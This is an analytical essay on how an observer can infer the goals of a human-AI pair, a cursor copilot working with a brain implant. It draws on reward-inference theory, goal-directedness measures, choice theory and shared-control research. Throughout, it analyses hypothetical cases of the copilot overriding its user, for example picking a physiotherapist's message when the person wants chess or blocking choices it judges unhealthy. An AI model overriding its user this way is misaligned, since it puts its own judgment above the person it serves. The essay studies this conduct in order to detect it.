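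Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a case that closely resembles a copilot overriding its user. A human's policy covers every situation, including those in which a machine has manipulated or coerced them. Suppose the person selects chess whenever the copilot is off and the physiotherapist's message whenever it is on. The behaviour rules out a person who always wants chess and always chooses rationally. It leaves three possibilities:

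- The person is rational throughout, and wants chess when the copilot is off and the message when it is on.
- The person always wants chess, but the copilot overrides them when it is on.
- The copilot overrides them, and by coincidence makes them select the message just when they want it.

Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding in terms of regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one for a given reward function. An AI overrides a human's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. This definition fits the complaint of a person who wanted chess and got the message instead. But an observer has to decide what the person wants before calculating the regret, so she cannot use the calculation to find out.

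### Whether simplicity selects the right split

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Simplicity also has the independent support that a good constraint needs, because nobody invented it to settle what a human-AI pair wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

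They argue that no compatible split can be much simpler than the policy itself, because the policy can be computed by applying the planner to the reward function. They add that a few short instructions can turn the policy into any of three degenerate splits (the habit, the goal of doing whatever the system does, and the anti-rational version), so these are always among the simplest.

For example, suppose the shortest program that reproduces the cursor pair's policy first computes what the person wants, and then how the copilot distorts it. The program's length would do little to show that the pair has the person's goal, because an observer could add hardly any code and call the output a habit of a pair that wants nothing, or reverse both the goal and the planner. The part of the program that computes what the person wants could be good evidence about the pair's goal, but that evidence would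 come from the program's structure and not its length.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the splits people find reasonable are more complex than the degenerate ones. Their arguments are mostly qualitative. A reasonable account of a human must specify the size of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and even with the order of questions, so a particular judgement contains information that isn't in the policy. If the conjecture is right, simplicity favours the wrong answer, and even if it isn't, simplicity still fails to separate a reasonable split from its reverse.

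Complexity also depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the reasonable split could be a single character long, so the results hold only for languages that express the basic operations briefly. What makes a language reasonable is an open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time, and requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. They argue that neither change rules out degenerate splits. An observer can meet the second requirement by treating the system as acting from habit in some situations and as wanting whatever it does in others.

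They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what other people want, so they must share such assumptions. Lewis tried to write some of them down as principles. But an assumption that works for one person may be useless for a pair, as Carla found.

### Which differences between goals matter

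Skalse and colleagues count ambiguity as harmless in a particular application if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result there. Doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each changes only the scale, like replacing Celsius with Fahrenheit. Potential shaping is harmless for anyone who wants an optimal policy, even if there is a change in how actions lead from one state to another.

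However, the discount factor has to stay the same. In the example with two states, suppose the pair becomes more patient, so that its discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Under R, it should still always select X. Under R′, staying on X now brings a total penalty of 10, while moving to Y and staying there brings a penalty of only 4, so the pair should switch to Y.

S′-redistribution is more dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose the pair chooses whether to aim at X or Y, but jitter in the equipment makes it hit the other item one time in five. If hitting X is worth 1 and hitting Y is worth 0, aiming at X is worth 0.8 on average. An observer could instead assign −1 to hitting X and 8 to missing it when the pair aims at X, and the average would still be 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 8 = 0.8. If new equipment reduces misses to one in twenty, aiming at X is worth 0.95 under the first rewards and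 −0.55 under the second. Aiming at Y is worth 0.05 under both, so under the second rewards the pair should now aim at Y.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the consequences of an action change, a reward function that fitted perfectly before could give that action any average reward. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the state an action leads to. If rewards depend only on the current state and the action, they cannot be shifted between possible next states (S′-redistribution). Observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments can also remove ambiguity about rewards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that this may fail when the planner, the process that turns rewards into behaviour, is unknown.

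The observers know the cursor pair's whole policy, so they agree about what it will do on any screen but disagree about which selections are errors. This disagreement matters once someone tries to correct the errors. Suppose the company offers to improve the pair so that it pursues its own goal perfectly. If the goal is the person's, the improved pair will always select Y on conflict trials. If it is the copilot's, the pair will always select X on those trials. If it is the opposite of the blend, the pair will start selecting Y on agreement trials, which serves neither the person's goal nor the copilot's.

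On these two kinds of trial, the same selections are best under the person's goal and under the blend, so the difference between the two is harmless for now. But suppose a conflict trial includes a third item, Z, which the person values at 0.8 and the copilot at 0.9. Z scores 0.825 under the blend and Y scores 0.75, so the company would make the pair select Z, although the person still prefers Y.

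Without assumptions about the planner, the company cannot even limit how badly an AI might serve the unknown reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function compatible with the behaviour. This worst case is taken over all compatible reward functions, including ones that nobody would take seriously. The company can ignore those only if it has some basis for calling them unreasonable.

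Assuming a particular planner is also risky. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results require the data to come from the process the observer assumes, and that people are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. If the copilot takes over on some trials, the weight of 0.75 could be precise but based on a wrong model of how the behaviour was produced.

These results show that a policy alone does not determine a goal, but they do not establish that the pair's goal is indeterminate, because other facts, such as how the person and the copilot produce the policy, might determine it. Some permissible goals may also be better than others. McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength that their framework allows many attributions, but they call the lack of a way to tell which are more natural or useful a crucial gap. They doubt that anyone would gain much by explaining a real agent's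 behaviour through a belief that it must act exactly as it does, and suspect that the solution lies in studying agents with limited memory and computing power. They are also particularly interested in studying interacting systems in future work. Their present framework has one agent and one environment, so it treats the person and the copilot as a single agent from the start.

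## What measures of goal-directedness report about a composite system

Many goals are compatible with the cursor pair's policy, but some might predict it much better than others. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of how well a goal predicts a policy, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on Dennett's idea that an observer may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps her predict it.

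### How to calculate MEG

The observer first chooses a decision variable, which the system controls, and one or more target variables, which it might care about. She then supposes the system has a particular utility function over the targets. In the agreement trials, the decision is the pair's selection, the target is the item that opens, and the utility function assigns 1 to X and 0 to Y.

Next, she works out how a system with that utility function would behave. For each average utility the system could achieve, she finds the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest entropy (a standard measure of unpredictability). She includes imperfect policies because, if she assumed perfect behaviour, a single error would refute the goal. Each policy reflects a goal and a level of success, and as little else as possible. For a single decision, these are the Boltzmann-rational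 policies.

Finally, she picks the policy from this family that best predicts what the system actually does, and calculates how much better it predicts than random guessing:

MEG = max over *m* of E[ Σ (ln *m*(*d*) − ln(1/*n*)) ]

Here *m* is a policy from the family, *d* is the option the system chooses and *n* is the number of options. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour.

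The cursor pair selects X on 80% of agreement trials, so the best *m* also selects X 80% of the time. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a fair coin. The pair's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). MacDermott and colleagues get the same figure for a mouse that moves towards cheese 80% of the time. A pair that always selected X would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

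Over 100 trials, the score adds up to about 19.3 nats, which means the pair's record favours a tendency towards X over a coin toss by a factor of *e*^19.3, or more than 200 million. MEG is therefore another way of expressing the evidence the observer already had. It is 0.19 per trial for the person's goal, the copilot's goal and every blend of the two, because they all give X a 1 and Y a 0.

A pair that *avoided* X 80% of the time would also score 0.19 for the goal of selecting X, because the family includes policies that do worse than chance. If a copilot overrides its user on 80% of conflict trials, the pair therefore scores 0.19 on those trials for both the copilot's goal and the user's. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance, good or bad, is an accident. For anyone who disagrees, they mention the option of making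 the score negative when the system achieves less utility than random behaviour would. This signed score is needed to tell who governs the pair, because it is −0.19 for the user's goal and still 0.19 for the copilot's.

Of the ten items on the screen, this pair selects the person's item 30% of the time and the copilot's item 30% of the time. The person's goal and the copilot's goal each score 0.15, and a blend that values the two items equally scores 0.38. The higher score doesn't show that the pair is one system with the blended goal, because the pair would behave the same way if the person and the copilot took control at random.

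### The agent in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes it up one square. It earns 10 in the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

In the first experiment, the agent usually made the best move but departed from it at a set rate. As this rate rose from 10% to 90%, the agent's MEG for the real reward function fell from 2.4 to 0.008. MacDermott and colleagues also used a small neural network to search for the utility function over the agent's positions that best predicted its moves. The score for that function fell from 26.1 to 0.09, so at the highest rate the agent did not appear to be pursuing any goal.

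In the second experiment, the agent behaved perfectly but its task became easier. The researchers extended the goal from one square to two, three and then four. MEG for the real reward function went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, while the score from the search stayed between 32 and 36. Although the agent would have earned the reward on any of the goal squares, it always headed for the nearest ones. A utility function that rewarded only those squares therefore predicted its path better than the real one did. (With a single goal square, the search scored slightly below the real reward function, which can happen because the search sometimes misses the best candidate.)

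The same thing could easily happen with the cursor. Suppose four of the ten items on the screen are messages from friends. The person would be happy with any of the four, and the copilot always steers to the nearest. "Open a message from a friend" gives each of the four a probability of one quarter, so it scores ln 10 − ln 4 = 0.92. "Open the nearest message from a friend" predicts every selection and scores ln 10 = 2.30. An observer who assumed that the highest-scoring goal was the pair's goal would conclude that the pair cares about distance, though the person doesn't and the copilot may only be taking the shortest route.

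### When a means looks like an end

MEG can also make a means look like an end in itself. Suppose the only way the pair's selections affect whether the clinic pays the company is by affecting whether the physiotherapist's message opens. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the pair's MEG for opening the message is at least as high as its MEG for the payment. They call this the theorem of pseudo-terminal goals.

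The proof turns any utility function over the end into one over the means. If the clinic pays for 90% of opened messages and a payment is worth 1, then opening a message is worth 0.9 and leaving it closed is worth 0. Every policy has the same average utility under both functions, so both predict the same behaviour. An observer who watches the cursor cannot tell whether the pair wants to read the message or to earn the payment. If the pair could also earn the payment by clicking an advertisement, the theorem would no longer apply, and the observer might learn something from whether the pair still opened the message.

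The theorem also means that an observer can find evidence that the pair has a goal without following the consequences of its behaviour very far, because a system that steers towards some outcome next week must also steer towards whatever leads to it tomorrow.

A system sometimes keeps pursuing a means when it no longer serves any end. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, move through small mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a third maze, with two equally short routes, it took the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal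 slightly less often than when there was no key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. They conclude that behaviour alone is not enough to establish a system's goals, and also examined the model's internal states.

### Choosing the target variables

The result also depends on which variables the observer picks as targets. Suppose half of the cursor pair's trials are conflict trials, and on those it selects Y, the person's item, two times in three. If the only target is which item opens, a utility function can favour X or Y but cannot depend on what the person wanted. The best score is then 0.009, for favouring X, which is the copilot's goal. If the observer adds the person's wish as a second target, she can also test the person's goal, which scores 0.113. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about instruction-following systems,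 which may seem aimless unless the instruction is a target.

Once the person's wish is a target, the observer can do even better with the blend that gives the person a weight of 0.75. It scores 0.125 because it predicts the pair's behaviour on both kinds of trial as well as any forecast could. This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because with these two targets she can find a utility function that fits any policy just as well by adjusting the values for each kind of trial.

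MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the observer can use any utility function, every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to the system's own actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would therefore be pointless. Their remedy is to leave a system's actions out of the targets, and they mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. The no-go theorem about deterministic policies shows what happens without some restriction of this kind.

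The observer specified the person's goal in advance, so it did not need this sort of adjustment, and it predicts the policy much better than the copilot's goal does. But this favours the person's goal only if the observer accepts MEG's assumptions about how the pair makes errors, because a different planner could make the copilot's goal fit the policy perfectly.

### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, but a system that isn't random need not have a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with mechanical rules. A "device" in their sense responds directly to its inputs, while an "agent" pursues one of a set of goals and makes errors at some unknown rate. The observer begins by thinking that the system is equally likely to be either, and then applies Bayes' rule:

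P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

*A* is the probability that an agent would have behaved as the system did, averaged over the possible goals and error rates. *D* is the same probability for a device, averaged over the possible rules.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the test classified it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were nearly 1,000 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92% probability of being a device, although neither kind of explanation predicted its movement well.

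The test gives no evidence either way on the cursor pair's 100 agreement trials. Suppose every screen looks the same, the possible goals are X and Y, and all error rates are equally likely at the start. Then *A* and *D* both equal 80! × 20! / 101!, and the probability that the pair is an agent is exactly one half. "It wants X" and "it has a habit of selecting X" are equally good explanations. Because an agent may have any error rate, wanting Y and failing 80% of the time is also as probable as wanting X and failing 20% of the time.

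The observer could learn more by moving the items around. Suppose X is on the left in half of the trials and on the right in the other half, and the pair selects it 40 times out of 50 in each position. Describing the pair as a device takes a separate rule for each layout, while a single goal covers both, so the odds are now about five to one that the pair is an agent. This applies Bennett's unity condition quantitatively, but it doesn't show whether the pair is pursuing X for the person or for the copilot.

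In one of the balloon experiments, the triangle set off towards one balloon, then turned round and went to another. An observer who allowed for changes of goal would confidently call it an agent, whereas one who assumed a fixed goal would call it a device. A human-AI pair that pursued the person's goal for an hour and the copilot's for the next could divide observers in the same way. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions, and they describe their probabilities as subjective.

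### Separating willingness from ability

A pair that misses X might not want it enough, or might be unable to hit it reliably, and MEG does not distinguish between the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's willingness to use the abilities it has:

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

*R* is how well the system performs on average, *R*₀ is how well it would do by acting at random, and *R*\* is how well it could do by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that the system performs as well as its abilities allow, and a negative score means that it performs worse than chance.

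Everitt and colleagues find *R*\* by testing each necessary ability separately. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but only roughly. The researchers first ask each model only to estimate a block's height. They then simulate the towers it would build if it were equally careful in the full task.

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered this task and three related ones on eight models, all of which now have newer successors. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but continued after measuring each one once. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only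 a little.

This measure might break the tie on agreement trials. Suppose tests show that the implant's signal identifies the item the person wants 80% of the time, and that the copilot can always steer to X. A pair trying to give the person their item could then succeed 80% of the time. The actual pair does so, and therefore scores 1 for the person's goal. The signal's inaccuracy would explain the 20 errors if the pair had that goal. But a pair with the copilot's goal could have reached X every time, so the score for that goal is only (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

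However, this assumes that the pair's task is to select the person's item, whatever it is. The person wanted X in every agreement trial, so a pair that ignored the signal and always selected X would have satisfied them 100 times out of 100. Measured against that alternative, the pair scores 0.6 for both goals. The first standard seems more reasonable, because nobody told the copilot that the person would always want X. But the observer has to supply the assumption about the task herself, along with test results that the record of selections doesn't contain.

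Everitt and colleagues also point out that they measured only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Its training might have given it other goals, such as keeping its answers short. Similarly, a low score for the person's goal might mean that the human-AI pair is only weakly goal-directed, or that it is strongly pursuing a different goal.

### Measures designed for groups

None of these measures starts by treating the cursor pair as two components. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) start with a group of agents and ask when an observer can model the group as a single agent and still predict its behaviour. They require the single-agent model to faithfully reproduce the cause-and-effect relationships in the detailed one.

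They illustrate this with a common type of learning program that consists of an actor and a critic. The actor tries to choose actions that get good predictions from the critic, and the critic tries only to predict accurately how much reward an action will bring. Neither is trying to maximise the reward, but the whole program acts as if it were. A person and a copilot could be like this if, for example, the person tried to make the copilot guess correctly and the copilot tried only to guess accurately. The pair would then have a goal that neither component has and that isn't a blend of their goals.

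A utility function that values all outcomes equally fits any behaviour, so Jørgensen and colleagues also define a non-trivial agent, whose behaviour must change in at least some circumstances. They show that a group may qualify as a collective agent under one definition of rationality but not another. Two observers could therefore agree on every causal detail of the cursor pair and still disagree about whether it is one agent.

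*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) proposes an index that combines five features: purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. It draws on American case law as well as philosophy, and leaves further validation to future work. A composite system could score highly because the person supplies the purpose and the copilot supplies the foresight. That score might help a regulator judge how much supervision the pair needs, but it would not identify the pair's goal.

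### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness, and they criticise MEG in particular. One of their objections is that the same behaviour can fit both broad and narrow goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a detail to a goal always produces another candidate, and they see no general way to tell which one the mouse has. Similarly, the person who opens a message from the physiotherapist might want that message, any news about their treatment, or an empty inbox. MEG does not solve this problem, and the CliffWorld results suggest that it tends to favour the narrower goal.

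Their second objection concerns two mice looking for the same cheese. Each mouse can see what the other does, so its best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. The causal diagrams behind MEG cannot contain such loops. Other methods can handle them, but the amount of calculation grows very quickly with the number of possible decisions. A person and a copilot may well get into such a loop. The person learns to exaggerate their signal because the copilot tends to ignore small movements, and the copilot learns to discount exaggerated signals. An observer has to deal with the loop to score the person and the copilot separately, but can ignore it when treating the pair as one system, because the loop is then inside that system.

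The most important objection is that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it, not a property of the system itself. They still think the measures can be useful, provided that researchers are open about their assumptions.

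MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They wrote that MEG should be understood as measuring the evidence a set of variables provides about a system's goal-directedness, and that a low score may only mean the observer left out the relevant variable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents the dependence on a framework as an advantage, because an observer has to state which goal she is testing when she calculates a score.

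Anyone who chooses the same variables and the same utility function will find that the pair scores 0.19 on agreement trials, which is a good answer to the charge that the scores are a matter of opinion. But the measure does not help an observer decide which variables to choose. On the mixture of agreement and conflict trials, an observer who chooses the opened item as her only target can correctly report a best score of 0.009, while another who adds the person's wish can correctly report 0.125.

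## Dividing one behaviour into the person's part and the AI's part

A goal-directedness score of 0.19 describes how strongly the cursor pair as a whole tends towards X, but not how much of that tendency comes from the person and how much from the copilot. Anyone who wants to know who governs the pair might therefore try to divide its behaviour into two contributions. Even in the easiest case, where the person and the copilot each have a perfectly definite goal, an observer who sees only what they select together may be unable to work out either goal.

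### Four ways to reach 80%

The pair selects X four times as often as Y, so its odds of selecting X are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is ln 4 = 1.39. Zero log-odds mean no leaning either way, and negative log-odds mean a leaning towards Y. In the simplest model, the person contributes an amount *a*, the copilot contributes an amount *b*, and the two add up:

ln(P(X) / P(Y)) = *a* + *b* = 1.39

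Many pairs of numbers have this sum. The table lists four and shows how often each component would select X if the other contributed nothing.

| *a* | *b* | Person alone | Copilot alone | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 50% | The person decides and the copilot has no leaning |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 67% | 67% | Both lean moderately towards X |
| 0 | 1.39 | 50% | 80% | The copilot decides and the person has no leaning |
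| −1 | 2.39 | 27% | 92% | The copilot overrides a person who wants Y |

All four predict that the pair will select X 80% of the time, so more trials would only make the observer's estimate of the sum more precise.

In the last row the person wants Y, so it describes conflict trials. The running example rules this out by stipulating that the person wants X, but nobody watching a real cursor can assume that. A relative looking over the person's shoulder would see the same selections whether the copilot was helping the person or thwarting them. Even if the relative knew that both components favoured X, *a* could be anything between 0 and 1.39. Conflict trials can supply a second equation only if the observer has some other way to find out what the person wants.

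The value of *a* alone would not show how much the person cares, because each component's contribution is its influence multiplied by the strength of its preference. Suppose strength runs from 0 to 10, and influence is the amount by which each point of strength shifts the log-odds. A contribution of 0.69 could come from a person with a mild preference of 1 and an influence of 0.69. It could also come from a person who desperately wants X, with a strength of 10, but whose implant picks up the signal so weakly that their influence is only 0.069. A better implant that raised the second person's influence to 0.69 would raise their contribution to 6.9, which means odds of about 1,000 to 1. The same implant would do nothing for the first person, whose influence is already 0.69.

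The weight of 0.75 on the person's goal, which the observers calculated from the pair's full policy, has the same weakness. The observers assumed that each component values its preferred item at 1 and the other item at 0. If the copilot valued its preferred item at 2, the same policy would give the person's goal a weight of 0.86.

### Explaining choices with several rankings

An observer might hope to learn more from a screen with many items than from one with two. The economists Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) study a version of this problem in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. They imagine an observer who knows what someone chooses from every possible menu, but nothing about the options or the circumstances. They consider only choosers who always make the same choice from the same menu, so the observer doesn't have to deal with errors.

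She first looks for a single ranking that puts the item chosen from each menu above everything else on that menu. Such a ranking exists exactly when an item chosen from a large menu is also chosen from every smaller menu that contains it. If no such ranking exists, she can use several rankings and require only that each choice be the best on its menu according to at least one of them.

No single ranking explains the choices of the pair that chooses in circles (X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X). Suppose the pair also picks X when all three appear. The ranking X, Y, Z, from best to worst, explains every choice except Z over X, and the ranking Z, Y, X explains that one. These two rankings fit what the person and the copilot preferred, because the person's ranking was X, Y, Z and the copilot favoured Z over X. But the rankings X, Z, Y and Y, Z, X also explain all four choices. An observer who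 settled on those two would conclude that neither component likes Z best, and would not attribute the person's real ranking to either.

Kalai and colleagues prove that *N* − 1 rankings are always enough to explain choices among *N* items. The observer picks any item, *b*, that the chooser does not select from the full menu. For each of the other items, she writes a ranking with that item first and *b* second. If the chooser selects an item other than *b*, the ranking that begins with that item explains the choice. If the chooser selects *b*, at least one item must be missing from the menu, and a ranking that begins with a missing item puts *b* ahead of every other item on the menu.

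With two items, one ranking is therefore always enough, so the observer never has to suppose that there are two goals to explain choices between X and Y. With ten items, she needs at most nine. As the number of items grows, almost every possible pattern of choices needs the full *N* − 1, which is why Kalai and colleagues regard an explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it uses. If two rankings were enough to explain the choices of a human-AI pair with ten items on its screen, those choices would be strikingly regular.

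It still wouldn't show that the pair has two goals, because the number of rankings can be larger or smaller than the number of goals. Suppose a faulty copilot always selects the person's second choice. Its selections depend on only one ranking, but an observer with a ten-item screen needs four to explain them. Or suppose the person likes short messages, the copilot favours long ones, and they compromise on the message of median length. (Every screen shows an odd number of messages, so there is always a median.) Two opposite rankings produce this behaviour, but with 100 messages in all, the observer needs more than 40 rankings and perhaps as many as 91. This is because the method explains each choice by a single ranking, so it can't represent a compromise between two. Kalai and colleagues themselves suggest that balancing two opposed considerations every time may explain such choices better.

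One ranking can also fit choices driven by two different goals. Suppose the person decides whenever they strongly want something on the screen, and the copilot decides the rest of the time. Every choice then fits a single ranking, in which the items the person strongly wants come first, in the person's order, and everything else follows in the copilot's order. The pair looks like one consistent agent, even though control switches between the person and the copilot from screen to screen.

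Under a slightly different arrangement, no single ranking can explain the pair's choices. The copilot lets the person decide unless the person's choice is too unhealthy, in which case it selects the healthiest item. The person likes chess best, then a film, then the physiotherapist's message. When the screen shows only the film and the message, the pair selects the film. When chess appears as well, the person chooses chess, but the copilot blocks it and selects the message. Adding chess changes the selection from the film to the message, whereas a single ranking would keep the film above the message whether or not chess was available.

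But an agent with only one goal can do the same thing. In an old example that Kalai and colleagues discuss, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but orders steak when the menu also offers frog's legs. The economist Amartya Sen explains the switch by saying that the diner learns something about the quality of the other dishes from seeing frog's legs on the menu. An observer who saw only the orders could not rule out this explanation, but might instead suppose that two people were taking turns to order.

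An observer could also specify how the components' preferences combine, as the additive model does, instead of letting one ranking decide each choice. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even a complete theory of how preferences combine typically has no testable implications unless the researcher also limits the number of "selves" whose preferences are combined. They conclude that researchers need reliable information about that number.

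The cursor pair seems to contain two selves, the person and the copilot, but each may divide further. The person may want both to rest and to recover, and the copilot may contain one program that predicts clicks and another that blocks unsafe ones. An observer who allows for four selves can explain more patterns of choice than one who allows for two, so she is less likely to discover that she is wrong. Even an observer who allows for only two would not necessarily learn what each one wants, since both explanations of the pair that chooses in circles use two rankings.

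### What a household's purchases reveal about its members

Economists have had more success with households. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, ask when an observer who knows only what a household buys, at many different prices, can recover its members' preferences and their power over decisions. They assume that the household is Pareto-efficient. This means that it never passes up an affordable alternative that would make one member better off and nobody worse off. A household of two then acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

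μ₁U₁ + μ₂U₂

The weights μ₁ and μ₂ represent the members' power, which can shift when prices or income change.

These shifts can reveal that there is more than one decision maker. A single consumer's reactions to prices are symmetrical. Once an economist adjusts for the loss of purchasing power, a rise in the price of tea affects coffee purchases just as an equal rise in the price of coffee affects tea purchases. In a couple, a price change may also alter the balance of power, which disturbs the symmetry, but only in a limited way because power can shift only toward one partner or the other. Chiappori and Ekeland report that in empirical studies, families of several people clearly fail the symmetry test, single people do not, and couples' purchases are consistent with the pattern for two decision makers.

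The pattern for two decision makers restricts behaviour only if there are more goods than members, so testing it on a couple requires at least three goods. By analogy, an observer of the cursor pair would have nothing to test if the screen showed only X and Y.

It is easier to detect that a household has two members than to find out what each of them wants. Without more assumptions, a continuum of different preferences and weights leads to exactly the same purchases. However, Chiappori and Ekeland give a mild condition that usually removes this ambiguity. Each member must have no interest in at least one good that the household buys. In a household of two, this means each member consumes something the other does not, such as their own clothes. If the members share all the other goods, the household's purchases then reveal how each member ranks the alternatives.

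If household members consume some of the other goods separately, an observer can learn less from the purchases. The observer can work out how price changes affect each member's welfare, but can't separate each member's preferences from their share of the household's money. Chiappori and Ekeland point out that this doesn't matter for judging whether a reform would help each member. It would matter for judging who is in charge, because that depends partly on who controls the money.

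For the cursor pair, the condition requires something that only the person cares about and something that only the copilot cares about. The copilot cannot read labels, so perhaps only the person cares whether a message comes from their sister. If the developers trained the copilot to keep movements short, perhaps only the copilot cares how far the cursor travels. In the additive model, changing the sender would affect only *a*, and changing the distance only *b*. An observer could measure both effects by seeing how often the pair goes further to reach the sister's message. But if the pair also had a constant leaning towards the left of the screen, the observer couldn't tell which component it came from.

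The observer would also need to know from some other source what each party cares about. Chiappori and Ekeland note that one cannot even tell from a group's purchases alone whether its members share a good or consume it separately. The observer may know from the copilot's design that it receives no labels, but she has less reason to think that the person doesn't care about distance, since longer movements take more time. The copilot may also learn from past clicks to favour the place on the screen where the sister's messages usually appear, and as it learns more of the person's tastes, there is less that only the person cares about.

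The pair also doesn't always choose efficiently. In each of the 20 agreement trials in which the pair selected Y, both components favoured X, and an efficient household would never make such a choice. The results for households therefore don't apply directly to the pair. The observer would first have to separate the pair's choices from its errors, which requires assumptions about the planner.

It is also impossible to recover the members' separate preferences when a household behaves exactly like a single consumer. Chiappori and Ekeland find it ironic that much research on households assumes just this behaviour. Similarly, the more closely the cursor pair behaves like one agent, the better an observer's reason to ascribe a single goal to it, and the less she can learn about its components.

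Even when recovery succeeds, the weights are defined only relative to the scale chosen for each member's utility. If an economist doubles one member's utility function and halves that member's weight, the household buys the same things. Influence and strength of preference trade off in the same way.

### What the weight in shared control measures

The developers of a copilot might think that they can avoid all this, because they wrote the software and can look up how much weight it gives the person. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, describe such a weight for robot arms that people control from a distance. At each moment, *U* is the position that the user's input calls for, and *P* is the position that the robot predicts the user wants. The robot then moves to:

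(1 − α)*U* + α*P*

The arbitration weight α ranges from 0, where the user has full control of the movement, to 1, where the robot does. Dragan and Srinivasa call this method "policy blending" and show that many earlier forms of assistance are special cases of it. For example, when a robot takes over completely near its target, α jumps from 0 to 1.

Suppose Y is to the right of the cursor and X is to the left. If the person's signal indicates a move of 10 pixels to the right, the copilot predicts a move of 10 pixels to the left, and α is 0.7, the formula gives 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, so the cursor moves 4 pixels to the left. Someone who saw only this movement and knew α couldn't work out the two inputs. Both could have been 4 pixels to the left, or the person's could have been 18 to the left and the copilot's 2 to the right.

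Dragan and Srinivasa recommend that α depend on how confident the robot is in its prediction. They call assistance timid if α stays low even when the robot is confident, and aggressive if α is high even when it is unsure. They had eight people use a robot arm to grasp the farther of two objects, and found that aggressive assistance was preferable on hard tasks, while opinions were divided on easier ones. In a later article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they conclude that arbitration should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user.

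The weight α describes who controls the movement, not whose goal it serves. Suppose the person wants chess and α is 0.9. If the copilot predicts this correctly, the person sets the destination, much as a taxi passenger does. But the person will usually get the physiotherapist's message instead if a copilot with the same α always predicts that they want it.

A low weight for the copilot doesn't guarantee that the person governs, either. Suppose X is at the top left of the screen, Y is at the top right, and the implant's signal points straight up between them. If α is 0.1 and the copilot always pulls left, the cursor will drift slightly left and end up nearer to X. The copilot then determines every selection, even though the person supplies 90% of the blend.

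Dragan and Srinivasa also prove that the user can always find an input that gets the robot out of a standstill, unless the software cancels whatever the user does. This result is reassuring, but it is much weaker than a proof that the user can reach what they want.

Much therefore depends on how the robot makes its prediction. It considers what the user has done so far and asks how well that fits each possible goal. If the user's path would be a long detour on the way to one object, that object is probably not the target. The robot can combine this evidence with a prior probability for each goal:

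P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

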